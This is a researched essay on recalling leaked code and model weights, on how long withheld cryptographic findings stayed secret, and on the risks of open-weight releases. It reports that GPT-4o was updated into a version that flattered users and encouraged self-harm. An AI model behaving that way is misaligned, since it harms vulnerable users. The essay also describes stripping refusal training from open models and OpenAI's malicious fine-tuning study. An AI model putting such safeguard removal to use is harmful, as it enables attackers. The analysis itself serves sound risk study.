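Anthropic reacted faster this time than any other owner in the table. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* puts the exposure at about three hours but gives no source for the figure. The file was about 60 megabytes, which takes half a second to download on a gigabit line. *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already forked the code more than 40,000 times when the company withdrew it.

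Late on 31 March Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that Meta's notice also relied on in substance. The law protects a site from being sued over material it promptly removes after such a notice. According to Ars Technica, Anthropic named one repository and nearly 100 forks, and stated that all or most of the other forks also infringed its copyright. GitHub then disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories. The leaked copy was in the same network as code that Anthropic had published on purpose, so many of the disabled repositories were legitimate copies of that code. Anthropic retracted most of the notice, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns*.

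GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of mistake. Its *A Better DMCA Process* explained that disabling a project used to disable all its forks automatically, even those that had changed a great deal. GitHub therefore began to require copyright owners to examine and report each fork. But it still acts against a whole network of more than 100 repositories if the owner states that most of them infringe. If Anthropic reports copies individually, it misses most of them, but reporting the whole network affects thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

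heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that programmers soon produced "claw-code", a new program modelled on the leaked one, which even a perfect takedown of the original would not have removed. Copyright covers a program's text but not its ideas, so a careful rewrite may not infringe it. In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic could pursue the leaked data but not the idea behind it. Readers had also learned about features and a model that Anthropic had not yet announced.

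Of these cases, the 2025 leak came closest to a successful recall. On 10 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported a repository of Claude Code's source to GitHub and listed about 190 forks. GitHub disabled 438 repositories. Anthropic had found fewer than half of the copies, and only GitHub, which records every fork on its site, could find the rest. In a second notice, Anthropic named a project built from code that its author had extracted from the official package, along with 11 forks. GitHub found 15 repositories in that network, three more than the notice listed, and said that users were still forking the project when the notice arrived. Five of the 11 accounts that had forked this project also appear in the first notice.

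After that the matter received little public attention. Most of the known copies were on one site whose owner cooperated. Anthropic also updated the program constantly, so the leaked version soon went out of date. Anyone who wanted the current version could use it, so few people had a reason to keep sharing the old code. The connection between the notices and the February leak is an inference, because the notices contain no explanation of how the code first got out. Nobody has counted the copies that people kept on their own computers.

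### What a platform can withdraw

Hugging Face, the main site for publishing model weights, can remove any file it hosts. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that the version's creator had openly advertised for cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the same creator still had another altered version on the site a month later, under a similar name. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the creator reported that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Thousands of models whose makers had removed the safeguards were also still up, including some by other people that were advertised for attacks.

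Hugging Face did not explain the difference. Its rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and a model without safeguards may not be designed for either. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply a model that answers. A rule about purpose is easy to apply when the creator states the purpose in the title, so creators can easily get around it by choosing another title.

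A capable person can also make the altered version again after its removal, because the original GLM-5.3 and tools like Weidmann's are public. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can do this themselves but sees a difference between that and offering such models to everyone. That seems right, because a platform can control how easy a model is to find and how many people come across it by accident. Those people may include would-be attackers who lack the skill to alter a model themselves.

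The following month Hugging Face disabled five more models, this time because they carried hidden malware that could harm whoever downloaded them. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 2,428 downloads. The creator of the largest group had uploaded two of the files on 22 and 24 November, and a researcher exposed them on 27 November after scanning all 3.27 million public models on the site. At least one copy remained on another platform. Recall has a better chance here than with any other file in this section, because people who hold copies would want to delete them if they knew about the malware, whereas those who held LLaMA or the pistol files wanted them. The hard part is reaching the people who hold copies.

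### What recall achieved

Removing a file from the big sites mostly affects people who would not look very hard for it. Before the LLaMA takedown notice, a user could get the model by running a script from GitHub; afterwards, they had to find a torrent or another copy of the script. Nobody measured how many gave up. In comments to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, which studied open weights in 2024, GitHub said that most things posted publicly stay obscure unless popular platforms spread them. If so, a platform that stops recommending and hosting a file can do a good deal to limit its spread, even if other copies remain. But removal can also backfire, as it did with the disc key, which became famous because of the removals.

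A company that builds a product on stolen weights has more to lose than a hobbyist, because it risks a lawsuit and the loss of its customers. It also cannot easily hide what it sells. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so legal demands should work better against them than against small models on home computers. By this reasoning, a leaked frontier model would be easier to suppress than LLaMA was, at least among people who want to serve it to many customers. A single user who rents a few chips for a week would be much harder to notice.

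Legal pressure can also lead to withdrawals years later. In 2026 Weidmann's project received a legal notice on Meta's behalf and withdrew its altered Llama models from every repository it controlled, according to Techyon. Meta had published the original models itself, under a licence, so it was trying to control later versions, not recall a leak. The notice reached a project with a known leader. People who had already downloaded the altered models kept their copies.

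Such partial measures can matter because a file eventually disappears if people lose copies faster than they make them. Takedowns rarely destroy the copies on private drives, but they make new copies harder to obtain. If holders were making 1.2 new copies for each one they lost, a takedown that cut copying by a quarter would lower the figure to 0.9, and the file would slowly disappear. If they were making ten, the same takedown would leave 7.5, which would barely affect the file's survival. The 2025 Claude Code leak may have been close to the first situation, while the disc key in May 2007 was clearly in the second.

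Recalls have worked best when no files got out. Value The Markets reports that in 2026 some paying customers of OpenAI's Codex, a coding service, briefly found unreleased models in a menu and tried them before losing access. In another incident that spring, described in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), outsiders reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model, reportedly by guessing its location. There is no report that they obtained the weights, although headlines called the incident a leak. People who lose access in this way keep whatever the model wrote for them, but they can't run the model again.

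### Leaks and recalls that nobody hears about

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed leak of the weights of a leading closed model. This is encouraging, but it rules out little more than leaks being routine. Suppose five companies have each guarded such weights for four years without a known leak. If the true risk were 14% per company per year, the chance of a clean record over those 20 company-years would still be about 5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak among the five companies in any given year would be 53%.

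The calculation also assumes that every leak becomes known. If only half do, the same record is compatible with a risk of 28%. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because someone posted the weights publicly. An intelligence service that stole a set of weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the company might never notice it.

When stolen files turn up in public, it can be hard to tell how many thefts there have been. In September 2026 someone offered Mistral's code for sale. Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the company denied a new breach and that the code looked much like what had leaked in May. A buyer might not be able to tell a second theft of the same code from a resale of the first batch. Either way, the files leaked in May had apparently not been taken back four months later.

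Successful recalls are missing from the record too. If an employee sends a file to the wrong customer and the customer deletes it the same afternoon, neither has any reason to tell a journalist. The 2025 Claude Code takedown is easy to study only because GitHub publishes the notices it receives. Cases become famous largely because recall failed, so counting them makes recall look more hopeless than it is, while thefts missing from the record make closed weights look safer than they are. Neither gap can be estimated from the public cases, so although these histories are good evidence of how recall fails, they are poor evidence of how often it fails.

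## Findings that were withheld: how long secrecy lasted

Cases of withheld findings can show how long people managed to contain them, whereas histories of leaked files begin after control has failed. It is often possible to learn later when the researchers had the finding, when somebody else worked it out and what people did in the meantime. The known cases leave out secrets that nobody has rediscovered or admitted to, so secrets probably last longer on average than these cases suggest.

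### Google's unpublished circuits

The best documented recent case concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures Bitcoin and much of the traffic on the web. A user picks a secret number and calculates a public key from it by repeatedly adding points on a curve. This is quick, but recovering the secret number from a 256-bit public key takes about 2^128 steps with the standard methods, far more than ordinary computers can manage. A large quantum computer could recover it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one large enough, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be. They count *logical qubits*, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and *Toffoli gates*, basic operations that largely determine the running time.

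Around June 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to carry out such an attack with about a tenth of the resources. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls planning to publish the method, as with earlier improvements, but meeting objections for the first time. Gidney thinks a quantum computer able to break today's cryptography is unlikely to exist within a few years, but puts the chance above 10%. If one arrives that soon, some companies will not have replaced their vulnerable systems, and a published attack might help attackers more than defenders.

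As a compromise, Google published the sizes of two quantum circuits in late March 2026, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). The circuits are the sequences of gates that carry out the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues estimated that either could break a key within minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

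They withheld the circuits but offered a *zero-knowledge proof* that they had them, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A public program tested the core of each secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted its qubits and gates. The proof showed that the program had run correctly and accepted the circuit.

*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that publishing every detail of a vulnerability may give attackers instructions, but users can't protect themselves if nothing is published. The computer industry usually compromises by telling the people who can fix a fault before releasing the details. With cryptocurrencies, even a false or exaggerated claim of an attack can do damage, because their value depends on public confidence. Google used a proof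 that let others believe its figure without seeing the method behind it. It also consulted the US government and urged other research teams to do the same.

### Why the secret lasted two months

On 1 June, 63 days after Google's paper reached a public archive, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria posted circuits of almost the same size. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) reports 1,192 qubits, compared with 1,175 for the smaller of Google's core circuits, and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He published the full design and code, along with a version that works for other curves of this type as well as Bitcoin's.

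Schrottenloher got the main idea from Google's own papers. The step in the attack that uses the most resources is a multiplication, and about four months before the proofs, Gidney's group had published a more compact way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher saw that it could be used in the attack. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, because circuits for different purposes share the same adders and multipliers. The group would have had to withhold other results to protect this one.

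Gidney also blames the announcement. Quantum computing is a tiny field, so announcing that a secret solution exists could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Those people would also know that they were not wasting their time, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's typology. A violent government can also learn from a published proof whose staff to threaten. Gidney now favours publishing openly.

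It is hard to tell from one case how much the announcement mattered. Nobody publicly matched Gidney's result in the roughly ten months before the announcement, and somebody did within two months after it. But the multiplication technique was in print for only the last four of those ten months. If rediscoveries came at random, once every two months on average, the chance of four months without one would still be e^−2, or about 14%. The earlier paper, rather than the announcement, could therefore explain much of the difference.

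The secret was also easy to uncover, because the key technique was already public and came from the same group. A finding that relied on unpublished techniques might have stayed secret much longer. The loss of secrecy did no immediate harm, because nobody yet has a machine that can run the circuits.

After Schrottenloher's paper, more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed in an open contest to shrink the core circuit (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026, *ECDSA.Fail*). By 26 July, 55 days after Schrottenloher's paper, they had reduced it to 1,151 qubits. The version adapted for the full attack used 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million Toffoli gates, compared with Google's limit of 2.7 million gates at 1,175 qubits. Long, Pender and colleagues caution that this comparison is only approximate because the counting rules differ.

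A later entry needed only 813 qubits, but circuits with so few qubits need far more gates. An 851-qubit entry used about 464 million gates. A companion paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), reports that contestants adopted the key technique only after Schrottenloher had published his version. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the companion paper and the paper that withheld the circuits.

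### What outsiders could not check

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits produced a rival proof. According to *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, Google's own software accepted it as evidence of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible for this task. Trail of Bits had found mistakes in the checking program that let a circuit hide the resources it used. Google corrected the program and revised its paper on 15 April. Trail of Bits stresses that Google's scientific claims were unaffected.

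Still, for those two weeks the proof gave readers less assurance than it appeared to. With no circuit to examine, they had to trust software rather than the judgement of quantum-computing experts. Schrottenloher's open design later gave better evidence that circuits of this size exist. Openness also helped expose the mistakes, since Trail of Bits could look for them only because Google had published the checking program with thorough instructions.

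The open contest's circuits, like Google's, are allowed to fail on a small share of inputs. Because the contest was open, anyone could run its circuits on new inputs and study the failures. Long and his co-authors repaired one circuit so that it passed 100,000 fresh tests without a detected error. The repair increased the circuit's size to 1,419 qubits, so some of the earlier reduction in qubits had made it less reliable.

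### When silence gives a secret away

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson heard of Google's plan in advance. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he doubted that the secret would last once other groups knew a smaller circuit existed. The plan reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in Britain in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. The cryptographers he most respects rejected the comparison and told him that their field had decades of experience with this question, and that the answer was to publish.

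Physicists at first published openly on nuclear fission, and news of it spread through the journals in early 1939. Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold the measurements that followed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists agreed to let a committee decide which papers the journals should delay. Most of the withheld work stayed unpublished until after the war.

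Secrecy may have slowed the German nuclear project. In 1941 a German laboratory wrongly rejected graphite as a reactor material. American physicists had made a better measurement the year before but had withheld it at Szilard's urging. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, because the German project also lacked money and priority.

In the Soviet Union, however, the silence drew attention to the work. Georgy Flerov had published a discovery about fission in 1940. In early 1942 he looked through foreign journals to see how others had responded, and found that papers on fission had almost disappeared. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme. Soviet spies had already reported on British work, so his letter was at most one cause of the programme that followed.

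A gap in the journals is stronger evidence of secrecy when readers would expect more papers. If a field normally produces ten relevant papers in a given period, and they appear independently, the probability of seeing none by chance is e^−10, or about one in 22,000. If it normally produces one paper in twice that time, the probability is 61%. Many researchers were working on fission in 1940, so the disappearance of papers about it was conspicuous. Nobody could have inferred anything from Gidney's silence, because it is normal for a researcher to take months to write up a result.

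In 1974 an IBM team designing the American encryption standard DES discovered a powerful attack now known as differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about it since 1974. The secrecy lasted some 16 years and did DES users little harm, because IBM had designed the standard to withstand the attack without explaining why. IBM could do this because one team controlled the design before anyone depended on it.

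### Stopping a publication in public

In March 1979 the US government obtained a court order that stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no access to secret documents. He had pieced the account together from public sources and interviews, but American law treats the design of such weapons as secret even if a private citizen works it out.

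By going to court, the government showed that Morland had got close to the truth. Other people tried to repeat his work, and one researcher found revealing reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

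The order had held for 191 days. The idea dated from 1951 and had been kept from the public for 28 years, but the Soviet Union had tested its own version by 1955, and five countries had hydrogen bombs by 1979. A magazine article also could not supply the materials or the tacit knowledge that a bomb requires, so the extra six months probably made little difference to anyone's safety. Supporters of the order could reply that nobody knew in March how much a description might help a country that was just starting, and that a mistaken publication, unlike a mistaken order, could not be reversed.

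In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each wrote a paper on how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread between mammals. That December, a US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details that would allow others to repeat the experiments. Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference, so the redactions would have protected only the data.

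The plan depended on getting the full text to the scientists and health officials who needed it. Officials could not find a workable way to do that, partly because of export and freedom-of-information laws. Researchers who track the virus in birds argued that they needed the details to recognise a dangerous strain. In March 2012, after both groups had revised their papers and supplied more information, the board cleared Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, four and a half months after the board's first recommendation, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, six months after it.

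Nobody rediscovered the withheld details in that time, so the case is weak evidence of how long they would have stayed secret. It is better evidence of the difficulty of redaction, which requires a list of trusted readers long enough to be useful and short enough to keep the secret. Officials in 2012 could not draw one up. The delay did give governments time to write new rules for such research, and flu laboratories voluntarily paused the experiments for about a year.

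### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said this was because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice that day.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models in the preceding months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses were mathematical, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They withheld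 their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

British officials confirmed on 3 December, two days before the joint statement, that a discovery had been made. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can too. If exactly two teams looked and both succeeded, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from few cases, gives a third similar team a 75% chance. But a team that found nothing would have had no reason to announce it. If five teams looked and only two succeeded, the same rule gives 43%. The companies also did not say that they had found the same weakness, and their work was not fully independent, since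 both train similar models on much the same literature. Even so, defenders would be unwise to rely on either company remaining the only one with its finding. The companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

The warning contained clues about which methods were weak, and within hours the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda was trying to identify them. The NSA had asked operators to list systems that used certain methods, including most 256-bit elliptic curves, but accepted some larger curves and the older RSA method as stopgaps. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also noticed that the agency now allowed combinations of old and new methods, which it had long opposed, and took this as a sign of hurry.

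*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) draws a less confident conclusion from the same list, because the agency's earlier guidance had already preferred those larger curves and RSA. If the NSA would have published much the same list without any discovery, the list is weak evidence of one. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) starts from the same earlier guidance but speculates that the agency had known of the weakness for a decade. Both interpretations rely on what the NSA stopped recommending in 2015, and outsiders cannot settle which is right without the details.

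Other hints followed. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) collects several, including a remark by the security expert Bruce Schneier that a reliable source had told him P-256, the most common standard curve, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers call a curve "broken" if any attack takes less work than expected, even if it still takes a great deal. Google's Chrome team announced plans to stop trusting certain P-256 keys in March 2027.

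In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) reports speculation, circulating by 5 December, that the strength of a 256-bit key has dropped from 128 bits to about 85, which would reduce the work of an attack by a factor of about seven trillion. By his rough estimate, breaking one key would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. Nobody has confirmed any of this. But if the rumours are right, people outside the two companies went in three days from knowing only that "some cryptography" was affected to knowing the family of curves and the approximate cost of an attack, which would greatly help anyone deciding where to search.

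A company's internal precautions can also give hints. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. The instruction, which int08h quotes, named the kinds of problem to avoid.

An older case suggests how quickly hints can let others work out a withheld method. In 2017 researchers announced that a widely used Infineon chip produced weak keys, and released a tool that recognised those keys while holding back the attack. They had told the manufacturer of the flaw about eight months earlier, and it had stayed secret until the announcement. According to a reader's comment under Aaronson's post, somebody else reconstructed the attack within a week of the announcement. Defenders needed the tool to identify which keys to replace, but it also showed attackers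 what the weak keys had in common.

Academic researchers may expose the new weaknesses independently. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a note submitted to the Czech news site Root.cz by the reader kjfriedo, describes a late-October preprint from researchers in Bochum. The preprint presents a faster method for attacking elliptic curves in general, but does not state how much computation it would take to break a real 256-bit key. It is not known whether the preprint is related to the companies' findings.

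Despite these risks, the companies and the government could not have followed IBM's example and repaired everything quietly. The cryptography runs in browsers, servers, banks and phones controlled by thousands of organisations, each of which has to make its own repairs. Even though Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what the problem is, they don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Other organisations had multi-year plans and were unlikely to change them without a reason.

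A reason without details is hard to act on, though. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently conflicting messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply while shares in security companies rose. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA was meanwhile recommending RSA as a stopgap, so an organisation with limited staff would replace different systems first depending on whose advice it followed.

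### When delay helps the defenders

The cases differ widely in what people withheld and in what they gained.

| Finding | How long it stayed secret | How it got out | What the delay bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime work on fission | About two years until Flerov inferred that it existed; five until official publication | Missing papers, spies | Perhaps a slower German project |
| Hydrogen bomb principle | 4 years from the Soviet Union, 28 from the public | Soviet research, then amateurs using public sources | Very little from the 1979 court order |
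| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Independent rediscovery | A standard that already resisted the attack |
| H5N1 details | 4.5 and 6 months after the board's request | The journals published them | Revised papers, new rules |
| Attack on Infineon keys | 8 months in private, a week after the announcement | Reconstruction from hints | Time for the manufacturer to prepare |
| Google's circuits | About 10 months in private, 2 after the announcement | The group's own earlier papers | Little, since no machine can run them |
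| Weaknesses reported in December 2026 | Some months in private; methods still secret on 6 December | Rumours only | A head start on replacing old systems |

For both Google's circuits and the Infineon attack, secrecy lasted much less time after the announcement than before it. Part of the difference is probably due to timing rather than to the announcement itself, because discoverers tend to announce late, when related work has accumulated and others are already close.

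If the methods of December 2026 were rediscovered as often as Google's circuits, once every two months on average, they would have about a 3% chance of staying secret until the end of June 2027. If rediscovery took a year on average, the chance would be 56%. The second figure may be closer to the truth, because the companies are not known to have published any key technique. But more people are looking, with better AI, and anyone who rediscovers the attack and intends to use it will not post it.

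Even a short period of secrecy can be worth having, depending on how quickly defenders act. Suppose they need a time *M* to replace vulnerable systems after a bare warning, and a shorter time *M*′ if the whole method is public and frightens them into hurrying. Suppose also that the method stays secret for a time *S* after the warning. Attackers then have *M* − *S* in which to use it if the discoverers withhold it, or none if *S* is longer than *M*. They have *M*′ if the discoverers publish at once. Immediate publication is therefore better only if

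*M* − *M*′ > *S*,

that is, if it speeds up the repair by more than the time the secret would have lasted. With seven months for the repair and two months of secrecy, publication would have to cut the repair to less than five months.

The cryptographers who answered Aaronson were in effect counting on this when they told him that if publication terrified people who still relied on vulnerable systems, that might be what needed to happen. Their reasoning works well for Google's circuits, because no attacker can use them yet and publication can only make people act sooner. Publishing an attack that works on existing computers is riskier, because many organisations cannot move much faster however frightened they are. Trail of Bits notes that the usual practice in software is to wait 30 days after a fix becomes available before publishing the details, which gives users time to install it and still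 lets other defenders learn from the flaw.

The inequality assumes that no attacker already has the method. If a hostile state found it first, secrecy protects nobody from that state, and publication helps if it speeds up the repair at all. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found the method separately, which makes it more likely that an attacker has it too and strengthens the case for both publishing and acting quickly.

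Neither policy protects messages that have already been recorded. In its December notice, the NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Replacing the cryptography protects later messages, but anyone who eventually obtains the method can still read the recordings.

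## Released model weights: measurements and experiments

The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses could publish a warning and hold back the methods. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot do this, because the file contains everything the model can do, including abilities that nobody has tested. But these releases are easier to study than leaks or secrets, because they happen in public and researchers can experiment on the same files that everyone downloads.

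### How many copies and how many variants

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and programs were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

A model's download count on Hugging Face is a poor measure of how many people use it, because the site counts requests to its servers. A company can add thousands of downloads if its software fetches the model every time it starts a new machine. Someone who downloads the file once and copies it to fifty computers adds only one. The count excludes copies from other sites and people who use the model through a hosting company, and it doesn't show what anyone did with the file.

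But even a very rough count is enough to judge whether a recall could work. If only one in a thousand of a single month's downloads left a lasting copy, there would be 3,000 copies, too many for any realistic clean-up to destroy.

People also change the models they download, commonly by removing the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), this used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. In July, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models under several labels that indicate missing safeguards.

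These figures count labels that uploaders chose. Several entries may contain the same altered model compressed to different sizes, and some altered models carry no label. It is also unclear how many of these models could do serious harm, since a small model without safeguards may just give bad advice more readily. The 6,500 are about 0.2% of the public models on the site. But one good altered copy of a capable model can supply everyone who wants one, so the number of variants matters less than how capable the best one is.

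### How far open models lag behind

Researchers measure the lag by finding how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model. The most recent estimates come from Epoch AI and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They mostly concern GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, successive models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

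| Assessor | Open models tested | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, from June 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's overall estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell from its earlier range of 6–10 months. The estimates use different tests, and a developer can train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at real work. All of them measure the lag behind closed models that evaluators could test, so the lag behind models that the leading companies keep private is probably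 longer.

The lag gives defenders some warning. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, its developer can restrict access, and defenders have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar model. That is useful but short, since Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, expect to need about as long just to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems. The warning also depends on the closed developer telling people what its model can do. If a company keeps a strong model secret, the public may first learn of the ability from an open release.

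### Why a repair does not reach every copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, every user was switched back. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people had already downloaded. OpenAI could publish a corrected version of that model but could not replace the existing copies.

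Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same point from a developer's perspective in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation. They write that a fix for an open-weight model only works if the people who run the model choose to install it. Many applications may also rely on one popular model, so a single flaw can cause failures in all of them, and anyone who has trained a variant has to repair it separately.

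How much this matters depends on the fault. Suppose that 100,000 organisations run a model, and that 95% of them install a correction within a year. If the fault causes accidents, such as wrong medical doses, the correction prevents most of the harm, because the people running the model want it to work. But it may prevent almost none of the harm from a model that helps with cyberattacks, because attackers want that help and will be among the 5,000 who keep the old version.

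UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that after releasing a model, a developer can still stop downloads to slow its spread and offer a safer replacement so that the old model goes out of use sooner. Both measures work mainly on ordinary users.

The GPT-4o case also illustrates a weakness of central control, because the faulty version reached users through an update they had not chosen. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the version it has tested, and nobody else can change or withdraw it overnight. This permanence is part of what such users want, although it also prevents a recall.

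### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

If nobody can repair every copy of a model after release, the developer has to find the dangers beforehand. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether the version they were about to publish refused harmful requests. But an attacker can change the model first, usually by *fine-tuning*, which means continuing its training on new examples. OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b.

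In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated what a skilled attacker could do with an open-weight model. This attacker had good data, OpenAI's own training methods and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

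They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. For biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The training improved the model's performance in biology considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The altered model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The altered model was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests at least one other open model came close to the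 unaltered gpt-oss.

The hacking results were weaker. The extra training made little difference, and every version scored below o3. None of the models, o3 included, could complete the exercises in a simulated computer network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that their model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but would struggle to do so on a live system.

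According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either area. OpenAI released the original and kept the altered versions private.

This was a much harder test than asking the model dangerous questions and recording its refusals. One bias made gpt-oss look worse than it was, because OpenAI did not give the competing open models the same extra training. Other limits biased the test in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues say they had fairly little training data and simple tools, and that an attacker might get further by training the model on the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

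A more basic limit is that the test measured what a skilled team could do with the model in August 2025. The weights will stay available while training methods improve, so by 2028 someone may be able to make the same model more dangerous than OpenAI could. A company can repeat the test every year on either an open or a closed model, but if the result gets worse, it can fully withdraw only the closed one.

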